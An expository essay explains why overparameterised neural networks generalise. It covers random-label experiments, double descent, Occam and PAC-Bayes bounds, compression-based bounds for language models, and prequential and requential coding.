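# Why neural networks generalise: compression, predictive processing and circuit accounts

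## Why is it surprising that neural networks generalise?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Nearly all of a network's parameters are weights. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. In a network that classifies images, the output is a probability for each possible label.

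Training begins with random weights and improves them by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how badly the outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and η is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, but that the field still has no unified framework to explain why the procedure works so well.

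The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Users care about the error on new examples from the same source. Researchers estimate this with the test error, which is the error on examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the error on new examples minus the training error. In *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, Isola (2024) illustrates a large gap with a filing cabinet that stores every training example beside its answer. The cabinet makes no training errors, but it is useless for photographs it doesn't contain.

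### What the classical theory leads one to expect

Statistical learning theory, developed from the 1970s onward, ties the generalisation gap to capacity, which is how many different patterns of labels a class of functions can fit. Isola explains that a function that fits the training data but fails elsewhere is a kind of false positive. With more candidate functions, it is more likely that one fits by luck, and each additional example eliminates some of the lucky ones. One standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can attach every possible pattern of labels. With n training examples, the theory bounds the gap by about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Once d is larger than n, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the gap.

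In the textbook picture, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a model's capacity increases. A model with too little capacity underfits, missing real patterns, while one with too much overfits, capturing accidents of the training sample and doing badly on other data. Zero training error was therefore a warning sign. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly even with random labels, so by this reasoning they should overfit badly.

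### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the capacity of ordinary networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks with the same settings on a copy in which a random label replaced each true one. Training on the random labels took only slightly longer and ended in a perfect or nearly perfect fit, even though those labels had no relation to the images. The table gives their results without weight decay (a rule that continually shrinks the weights) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). On the true labels, all three networks reached 100% training accuracy.

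| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, a bigger Inception network fitted over 95% of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, so the networks were learning the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

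This rules out any explanation based on capacity alone, because capacity does not depend on the labels. The same architecture and training method produced a small gap with the true labels and a gap of about 90 percentage points with random ones. Nor does it help to suppose that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error on the random labels would have been high, and it was not. Other standard measures have similar problems. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random plus and minus signs, is near its maximum of 1 for networks like these. Uniform stability, which limits how far the result of training can shift when one example changes, does not depend on the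 labels.

Neural networks generalise well even without the usual safeguards against overfitting, though these help. Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels with both weight decay and data augmentation, and about three points less without them.

All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the theorems give conditions that guarantee good performance for every possible source of data, and overparameterised networks fail to meet them. A learner without this guarantee may still do well on the data people actually have. So the explanation has to involve the data, the particular function that training finds, or both.

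### Double descent

Test error also behaves unexpectedly as a model grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed. As they added features, test error fell and then rose, as textbooks describe, to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the data. Beyond that point the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. They called this curve double descent. They argue that a larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, some of them smoother and with smaller weights, and that the fitting procedure picks those. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports the same peak in deep networks, as well as cases where more training data makes the result worse.

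It is unclear how much double descent matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that it generally does not appear when developers scale up language models, perhaps because ordinary regularisation removes the peak. Some published curves may result from how the experiments were set up. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) traces one second descent on handwritten digits to a change in how the experimenters set the initial weights. Theorists can derive the curve exactly for linear models and their close relatives, but the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes deep networks as a more complex case.

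### Two questions, and whether there is a mystery

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that people often conflate. The first, which the statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995, is why high-capacity networks generalise at all. The second is why some networks that generalise do so better than others, and how to improve them. Zhang and colleagues' results raise both questions. The plain network has slightly more parameters than Inception and also fits the training data perfectly, but it scores 52% on the test images while Inception scores 86%. The second question concerns this gap. The first and more basic question is why even the plain network scores far above the 10% expected from guessing. There are 10 to the power 10,000 ways to label CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, all compatible with a perfect training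 score. Almost all of these labellings would be about 10% correct, yet training finds one of the rare labellings that are much more accurate.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the basic puzzle is overstated. He explains generalisation through a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit equally well, without ruling any out. His example is a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient on the jth power and γ is greater than 1, so the penalty is much heavier on high powers. The polynomial closely recovers a simple curve from points on it, but it can also fit pure noise. Like neural networks, it can memorise anything and still generalise when the data have a simple pattern. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an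 older statistical method, and traces double descent back to at least 1989. He argues that long-standing bounds giving better guarantees for compressible solutions cover all these cases, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not.

Wilson is right that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks, and Mingard and colleagues observe the same of kernel methods and Gaussian processes. It is less clear that this resolves the puzzle. Wilson wrote the penalty into his polynomial, but nobody wrote a comparable one into Inception, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions more strongly. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. A preference for simple functions also helps only if the data happen to suit it, and that assumption needs its own defence.

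Wilson still thinks three properties distinguish neural networks, though he considers none entirely unique to them. The first is that networks learn their features, and so learn which inputs to treat as similar, while most other methods combine features fixed in advance. For example, a network can learn to group two photographs of faces turned at the same angle even when their pixels differ greatly. The second is that networks are unusually universal. One design, the transformer, now handles text, images and much else, even though, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method beats another on average over all conceivable problems. The third is mode connectivity. Separate training runs end at different weights, but researchers can find simple paths between them along which the training loss stays close to zero.

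### Prediction loss as a code length

Describing solutions as "compressible" relies on an equivalence between prediction and compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of some images to a receiver who has the images and the same trained network. They can agree on a code that gives short codewords to labels to which the network assigns high probability. In the best such code, a label with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. A label with probability 1/2 needs one bit, one with probability 0.99 needs about 0.015 bits, and one with probability 0.001 needs about ten. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the average of this quantity, generally with natural logarithms, which changes only the unit (to "nats"). Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the length of the message.

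Cheng and Spiegel (2026) apply the equivalence in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained image networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction for such labels is an even guess among the ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.303 nats (3.32 bits) per label. Near the double-descent peak, single networks had a loss of 8.659 nats on new labels because their predictions were confident and wrong. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of many networks sampled by a noisy form of training, the loss fell back to 2.303. This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted network rather than from the size of the model.

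The message must also include the network, because the receiver needs it to recover the labels. Without a network, 50,000 random labels in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to send. With the Inception network that memorised them, the labels themselves take almost no bits, but the network's weights take about 53 million bits when written as ordinary 32-bit numbers. That figure greatly overstates how much information the weights hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates from training on random strings that GPT-style models can store about 3.64 bits per parameter. On real text, the same models memorised until they reached that capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns.

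The ideal measure of such lengths is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million zeros have low complexity, since one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them all. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use upper bounds, such as the size of a compressed file.

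### Three accounts

According to the compression account, networks generalise because training finds functions with short descriptions, and there are too few short descriptions for one to fit a large dataset by luck. This account most directly addresses why networks with so much capacity generalise. It needs evidence that trained networks are compressible and an explanation of why training would favour compressible solutions.

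According to the prediction account, a network can predict data well only if it learns to represent the process that produced them, and this representation remains useful on inputs outside the training data. Neuroscience has a similar theory, predictive processing, which holds that brains perceive by predicting their input and using the errors to correct their predictions.

Proponents of the circuit account try to explain generalisation by identifying circuits inside the trained network. A circuit is a connected part of the network that carries out a recognisable computation. They try to show that this computation gives right answers on new inputs where a stored table of examples would fail. Much of the best evidence for this account comes from small networks that first memorise their training data and only much later begin to generalise, an effect known as grokking.

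## How can a short description guarantee good performance on new data?

The compression account rests on a theorem with a short proof, called the Occam bound after Occam's razor. It gives an upper limit on a model's error on new data, calculated from its training error, the number of training examples and the length of the model's description in bits.

### Deriving the Occam bound

Consider a single classifier h, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Let R(h) be its true error, meaning its error on new examples, and R̂(h) its training error on n examples, each an independent draw from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the sample flatters h by more than a margin ε:

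P(R(h) − R̂(h) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.005. So with 95% probability, the true error of this one classifier is at most about half a percentage point above its training error.

This guarantee does not cover a trained network, because training chooses the network after seeing the examples and may pick one that fits them by luck. The solution is a guarantee that holds for all candidates at once. Before seeing the data, give each candidate h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow that candidate a failure probability of only δP(h). The chance that any of the guarantees fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), and this sum is at most δ. Putting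 δP(h) in place of δ in the formula for ε gives a bound that holds for every candidate simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Code lengths can supply the weights. Take any binary code for models in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can tell where each one ends. If K(h) is the length in bits of the codeword for h, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the numbers 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1. With these as the weights, ln(1/P(h)) equals K(h) ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound:

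R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The square-root term is the penalty for complexity. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.08 for a 1,000-bit model, 0.26 for a 10,000-bit model and 2.6 for a million-bit model. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound for the million-bit model guarantees nothing. A bound is non-vacuous if the error it guarantees is lower than that of random guessing, which is 90% for ten classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with no training errors, the bound is non-vacuous only if the description is shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. This is a small fraction of the 53 million bits in the Inception network's uncompressed weights.

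Unlike a bound from VC dimension, this bound can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. If a network has memorised random labels for a set of images, running it on those images recovers the labels. Those 50,000 labels almost certainly have no description much shorter than 166,000 bits, so the network can't have one either, and its penalty is at least about 1.07. A network with the same architecture that learned the true labels may have a much shorter description and a useful guarantee.

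### Priors and PAC-Bayes bounds

The weighting P is called a prior, but it need not express anyone's beliefs. Wilson stresses that the bound holds even if the training method doesn't use P and even if P gives no weight to the true rule behind the data. P only has to be fixed before anyone sees the training examples, and a poor choice loosens the bound without making it false.

The usual choice, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, weights each model by 2^(−K), where K is now the model's Kolmogorov complexity given its architecture. In practice, the size of a compressed file serves as an upper limit on K. Marking the end of the file adds roughly twice the base-2 logarithm of its length, or about 27 bits for a 10,000-bit file. One can then calculate a bound by training a network, recording its training error, compressing the network and putting the file size into the formula.

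PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution Q over models. They limit the average true error of models drawn from Q. In a standard version, which Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state for losses with a limited range, the penalty for classification error is

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

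KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If Q contains only one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the Occam bound. Spreading Q over many models can reduce it. Suppose the networks that fit the data well hold a share 2^(−10,000) of the prior's total weight, and Q is the prior restricted to those networks. The divergence is then 10,000 ln 2, the same as for a 10,000-bit model, even if writing down any one of the networks would take millions of bits. The divergence is smaller because Q does not specify which of the good networks is meant.

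### Image classifiers and the first bounds for language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits. With random labels on the digits, their bounds became vacuous, as they should. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, which makes the finished network hard to compress, so in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues restricted the training. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Mw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, M is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of adjustable numbers. A receiver can regenerate θ₀ and M from a random seed, so the file needs only w, rounded to a few levels and compressed. According to Wilson, their bound for a network with millions of parameters guaranteed a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%, with 95% probability. The simple formula above would give that figure only if the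 description were shorter than 4,000 bits, even with no training errors.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, adapted the method to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The proof assumes that examples are independent and that the loss has an upper limit. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the researchers treated each document as one example. The loss has no upper limit because a model can give a probability near zero to the token that comes next, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α) bits.

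The first non-vacuous bound for a language model was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. It applied to a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Compression made the model much worse. Its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture with ordinary training had a measured loss of 4.35 bits but a vacuous bound of 70.76, so a vacuous bound is no evidence that a model generalises badly.

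The main constraint was the number of documents, which is far smaller than the number of tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. At each position in the training text, it compares the model's loss on the actual next token with its expected loss if the source drew that token again after the same preceding text. Each difference has an expected value of zero given the preceding text, even though the tokens depend on one another, so Azuma's inequality, which applies to such sequences, can replace Hoeffding's.

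With 1.2 trillion tokens, much milder compression was enough. Rounding the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 models to about two bits each gave bounds of 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. These models write good text. To check that such bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues also computed them for Markov chains, which predict each token from the few before it using stored counts. On one dataset, the best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits per token, against 7.6 for GPT-2.

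The token-level bounds, however, cover only new continuations of passages in the training text, not new passages. They are also looser for larger LLaMA2 models, although larger models generally predict better.

### Why the bounds can tighten as models grow

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, examined the effect of size in models that make the best use of a given amount of computation. Such models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the data grows in proportion to the model. The important quantity is the complexity per token C, which is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving aside a negligible term for the failure probability, their bound is

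true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

The first added term multiplies the complexity by ln V, the loss from random guessing. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the value expected from the model's own predictions. The term √(2C) accounts for mixing in uniform guesses. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

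A new inequality takes account of this variation. A sum of small, steady deviations stays closer to its expected value than a sum of erratic ones, so when Σ is small the main term can shrink in proportion to C rather than √C. Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter. C is then about 1/9, and Σ and the quantisation gap are each about 0.1. The added terms are roughly 11/9 + 1/30 + 1.4/3 + 1/10, or 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, so the loss is guaranteed to be below 4, compared with about 11 for guessing. With the older inequality, the main term would be about 2.6 instead of 11/9.

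They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, rounding each parameter to four bits. They left out the largest model because it did not work properly after the rounding. Among the others, the bound, training loss, loss variation and quantisation gap all fell as model size increased. But C ln V, the largest of the added terms, stayed constant because the bits per parameter and parameters per token were both fixed. If every parameter really held four bits of information, the guaranteed gap would never shrink to zero.

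Finzi and colleagues therefore estimated how much information training puts into a model, using the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This is a form of prequential coding, in which a sender encodes each piece of data with a model trained only on the earlier pieces. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Since the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the information per token falls as models get larger. For the Pythia models, the estimate was still larger than the four-bit file, and they expected it to become smaller only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. It was also only an estimate, since they did not produce a file that could be decoded.

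### Requential coding

In July 2026 a group that included Finzi and Wilson found a rigorous code that shows the same trend at much smaller sizes. The method of Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, uses two networks, a teacher and a student, usually with the same architecture and starting weights. The teacher trains on real data. The student is the network whose description length they want to know, and it trains only on samples of its own output. A sender and a receiver each hold a copy of the student, and each training step works as follows:

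1. Using a shared random seed, both sides can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of text from the student.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher, accepts one candidate by a rule that makes it equivalent to a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted candidate.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch, so the copies remain identical.

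The transmitted numbers, the starting weights and the training rule together describe the student completely, so the receiver doesn't need the teacher or the real data.

Each message takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P the student's. Suppose a batch is a single coin toss, and the teacher gives heads a probability of 3/4 while the student gives it 1/2. Sending a particular toss drawn from the teacher would take 0.81 bits on average. The divergence is only 0.19 bits, because the receiver can use any toss drawn with the teacher's odds. Where the two networks assign the same probabilities, the message takes close to zero bits, however unpredictable the text is. Prequential coding, by contrast, must encode every random detail of the real data. In experiments on text and images, requential coding used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per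 token. Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible for batches of over 100,000 tokens.

Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by adjusting the teacher in two ways. They averaged its recent weights to remove noise that the student would otherwise need extra bits to follow. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrained it on real data until it recovered its earlier loss. This usually produces an equally good teacher that is closer to the student.

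They tested models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages encoded character by character, and models with up to a billion parameters on FineWeb, another web dataset. For compute-optimal models, the code came to about one bit per parameter. They put the code's length into Finzi and colleagues' bound. With 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 nats per character for the smallest model to 1.38 for the largest, compared with 4.56 for guessing at random among the 96 characters. When they increased the amount of data along with model size, the guaranteed gap at 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats. These figures are per character, so they are not comparable with Finzi and colleagues' per-token figures. In the compute-optimal experiments on both datasets, the requential bounds were tighter than those from an idealised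 four-bit rounding that was assumed to do no damage.

The bounds tighten because larger models learn more from each token. They need fewer bits to reach a given loss, even though they have more parameters. In their compute-optimal experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that description length per parameter fell as a power of model size, once they excluded the smallest models. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, description length per token falls too. If this trend continues, the bound on the generalisation gap will approach zero. Memorisation also increases description length. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, training loss kept falling but description length rose faster, and the best guarantee came after about one pass through the data.

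Some of this compression comes from computation. The receiver decodes the student by repeating its training, which uses more computation when the student is larger. Encoding is much harder, because the search for an acceptable candidate takes time exponential in the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the code's length from the two networks' predictions, without transmitting a model. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that a short code exists.

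### What the bounds certify

A test set is enough to estimate a network's error. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points for a finished classifier of any size. Compression bounds matter because they offer a reason for the low error, so it matters which model that reason applies to.

In most of these results, the guarantee applies to a compressed stand-in for the model people use. The stand-in for GPT-2 was a much worse model. Requential coding describes a student network, so its guarantee applies to the student and not to the teacher, which is the network that learned from real data. The student's loss closely follows the teacher's.

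Bazinet and colleagues extend the guarantee from a compressed stand-in, h, to the original classifier, f. Whenever f is wrong, either h is also wrong or the two disagree, so f's error is at most h's error plus their rate of disagreement. Estimating that rate requires new inputs but no labels. For an unmodified image network with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, this method guaranteed an error of at most 35.06%. Older bounds that apply directly to the original network were either close to 90% or far above 100%.

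The stand-in itself had a guarantee of 20.15% and a description of only about 0.03 kilobytes. However, the description covers only the adjustments made after the network had already trained on half of the training set, and these improved it marginally if at all. Most of what the network had learned was in that starting point, which the description leaves out. Bazinet and colleagues got their best guarantee, 17.36%, from a stand-in trained on a random subset of the data and checked on the rest. This is in effect a test-set bound and doesn't use any measure of complexity.

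In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with automatically checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. They first trained a large update to the weights, then trained a tiny update to imitate its results, and calculated the bound for the tiny one. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above that of the original model and only 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy. This is strong evidence that the gains from fine-tuning carry over to new problems from the same source. It does not explain why the original model generalises, because the short description covers only the update. The guarantee also does not extend to problems from a different source.

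Their procedure also illustrates that the theorem gives the same guarantee for a short description whether gradient descent, imitation or luck produced it. The Occam bound shows that a network with a short description and a low training error will generalise, but it gives no reason to expect training to find such a network. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why trained models have low complexity.

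### The objection to uniform convergence

The union bound makes a guarantee hold for all candidates at once, so it covers whichever one training selects. The general approach is called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that for some problems it must fail, however skilfully one applies it. The natural way to tighten such a bound is to consider fewer candidates. They consider as few as possible, keeping only the classifiers that gradient descent actually produces, all with test errors below some small ε. Even then, the tightest two-sided bound, which limits how far true error can be above or below training error, exceeds 1 − ε.

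Their linear example shows why. Each input has a part that reveals the label and a very long part that is random noise. Gradient descent learns the useful part, but it also adds the noise from every training example to the classifier's weights. This stored noise has little effect on new inputs, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, gives a new dataset that is exactly as likely as the original. But the classifier misclassifies every example in it, because the stored noise now pushes against each label. A bound that covers this classifier on all typical datasets must therefore allow for a difference of nearly 1 between its true error and its error on the sample.

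A well-known theorem appears to contradict this, since it says that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability is a stricter requirement than one algorithm's success on one source of data, so the theorem does not settle whether uniform convergence can account for that success. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan says that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

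The non-vacuous bounds are a partial reply, since they use a weighted form of uniform convergence and work for real networks, at least compressed ones. But the Occam bound has a two-sided version with almost the same penalty, so Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies to it too. In their example, no code fixed in advance can give short descriptions to most of the classifiers that gradient descent produces, because the weights contain noise from the training set. These classifiers still generalise, so a short description is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary.

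A stand-in classifier without the stored noise would have a short description and a similarly low error. It would rarely disagree with the original classifier on new inputs, so the method of Bazinet and colleagues could transfer the guarantee from the stand-in to the original. The short description would then account for the useful part of what the original learned, and the low disagreement on new inputs would show that the stored noise is harmless.

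## How is the complexity of a trained network measured?

The Occam bound can be calculated from a network's encoded length under any code fixed in advance, but that length varies greatly between codes. Researchers therefore measure a trained network's complexity by the shortest encoding they can find, or by a property of the network that predicts how short an encoding could be.

### Two-part codes

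The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, compares models by the total length of the message needed to send the data. In its most direct form, a two-part code, the sender transmits the weights θ and then uses the network's predictions to encode the labels:

total length = L(θ) + Σ log₂(1/p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ))

L(θ) is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of example i. A more complex model is worth using only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights.

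The simplest code uses 32 bits for each weight. As with the Inception network, this takes far more bits than sending the labels without a network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much information training put into them, because many digits of each weight can change with almost no effect on the predictions, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several ways of sending the CIFAR-10 labels to a receiver who has the images. The lengths in the table include the description of the model. For the two-part codes, they count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer.

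| Code | Length in bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess among ten classes | 166,000 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Two-part, heavily rounded weights | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Two-part, 2,900 adjustable numbers | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 89,000 | under 70% |
| Prequential | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The code with 2,900 adjustable numbers uses the same kind of restricted training that Lotfi and colleagues later used for their bounds. The variational code describes a probability distribution over weights instead of exact values. The length of its model description is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from a prior, as in a PAC-Bayes bound. When Blier and Ollivier trained networks to minimise the total code length directly, they got codes about twice as long as the prequential ones and less accurate networks, and they could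 not fully explain why.

The variational code separated learning from memorising. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, information in the weights made up about half of the message encoding the true labels. With random labels, the same training produced networks that guessed evenly among the digits and whose weights held no information about the labels. No code could have done much better, since random labels are almost certainly incompressible.

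### Prequential codes and regret

A prequential code avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver both have the images, and they agree on an architecture, starting weights, a training procedure and a random seed. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes a first block of labels with even guesses.
2. Both sides train their own copies of the network on all the labels sent so far. The copies stay identical because the procedure is the same.
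3. The sender encodes the next block with the network's predictions, and the receiver uses the same predictions to decode it.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label, then train on the whole dataset and obtain the same final network.

Suppose there are two possible labels and four examples, and the network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 in turn. Encoding the labels takes 1 + 0.515 + 0.152 + 0.074 = 1.74 bits, compared with 4 bits if both labels were always given equal probability. The final network, trained on all four examples, gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, so a receiver who already had that network would need only 4 × 0.074 = 0.30 bits. The regret is the total code length minus the code length under the final model, which here is 1.44 bits. Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the amount of information that the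 trained weights contain about the data.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) defines the description length of the final model as the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which Finzi and colleagues also used. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts the final model's loss on test data instead of its training loss. The two definitions give different results when a network memorises random labels. With random CIFAR-10 labels, each new label takes at least 3.32 bits to encode on average, however many earlier labels the network has memorised. Subtracting a training loss of zero leaves a regret of at least 166,000 bits, which is the information the network memorised. Subtracting a test loss equal to the average loss on new labels during training leaves nothing, because the memorised information does not help to predict new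 labels.

With the true labels, Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code for MNIST took 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for even guesses, and the network reached 99.5% test accuracy. So a network with many parameters can still compress its data. Much of the code length came from early predictions. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than even guessing after about 1,000 examples, but its total code became shorter than the even-guessing code only after about 5,000. The regret includes the extra bits from these early predictions, so it can be much larger than the information in the final weights. Qiu and colleagues' requential codes were 10 to 100 times shorter, which suggests that the regret is often much larger.

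Blier and Ollivier also point out that the prequential code is short because the network generalises well at each stage. The code's length therefore measures how well the network generalises from smaller training sets, and can't explain why it generalises.

### What regret says about the weights

Every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, so it isn't obvious that any part of the message describes the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a theorem that connects the two. Keep the training images fixed and let the labels vary as they would if the source drew them again. Let T(θ) be the probability that training then ends at the weights θ. If training has no randomness of its own, the theorem states that

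expected regret ≥ expected value of log₂(1/T(θ)) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term on the right is the length of the weights under the best code for this training procedure. The second term measures how inefficiently the networks learned, where P is the true distribution of the labels and Q is the distribution implied by the sequence of partly trained networks. Because the second term is never negative, the expected regret is an upper bound on the expected description length of the weights. When training is random, the first term becomes the mutual information between the weights and the labels.

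The proof assumes that the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, in the sense that it gives the training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would after seeing the weights. This fails if the network underfits, and can fail if the network memorises so strongly that the weights nearly identify the labels. Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly, because nobody can calculate T(θ) for a deep network.

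The description length in the theorem is also unusual, because a sender could use the code behind it only if they knew the true source of the labels. If the images completely determined their labels, training without randomness could end at only one setting of the weights. The weights would then take zero bits to describe, however complicated the function they computed.

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it is always vacuous. Their proof adds the number of bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set, about 39,000 for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The underlying theorem rules out only outcomes whose probability under a random split of the data is below a threshold. The extra bits push that threshold below the probability of any single split, so the bound allows an error on every test example even when the regret is zero. The support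 for regret as a predictor of generalisation therefore comes from their experiments.

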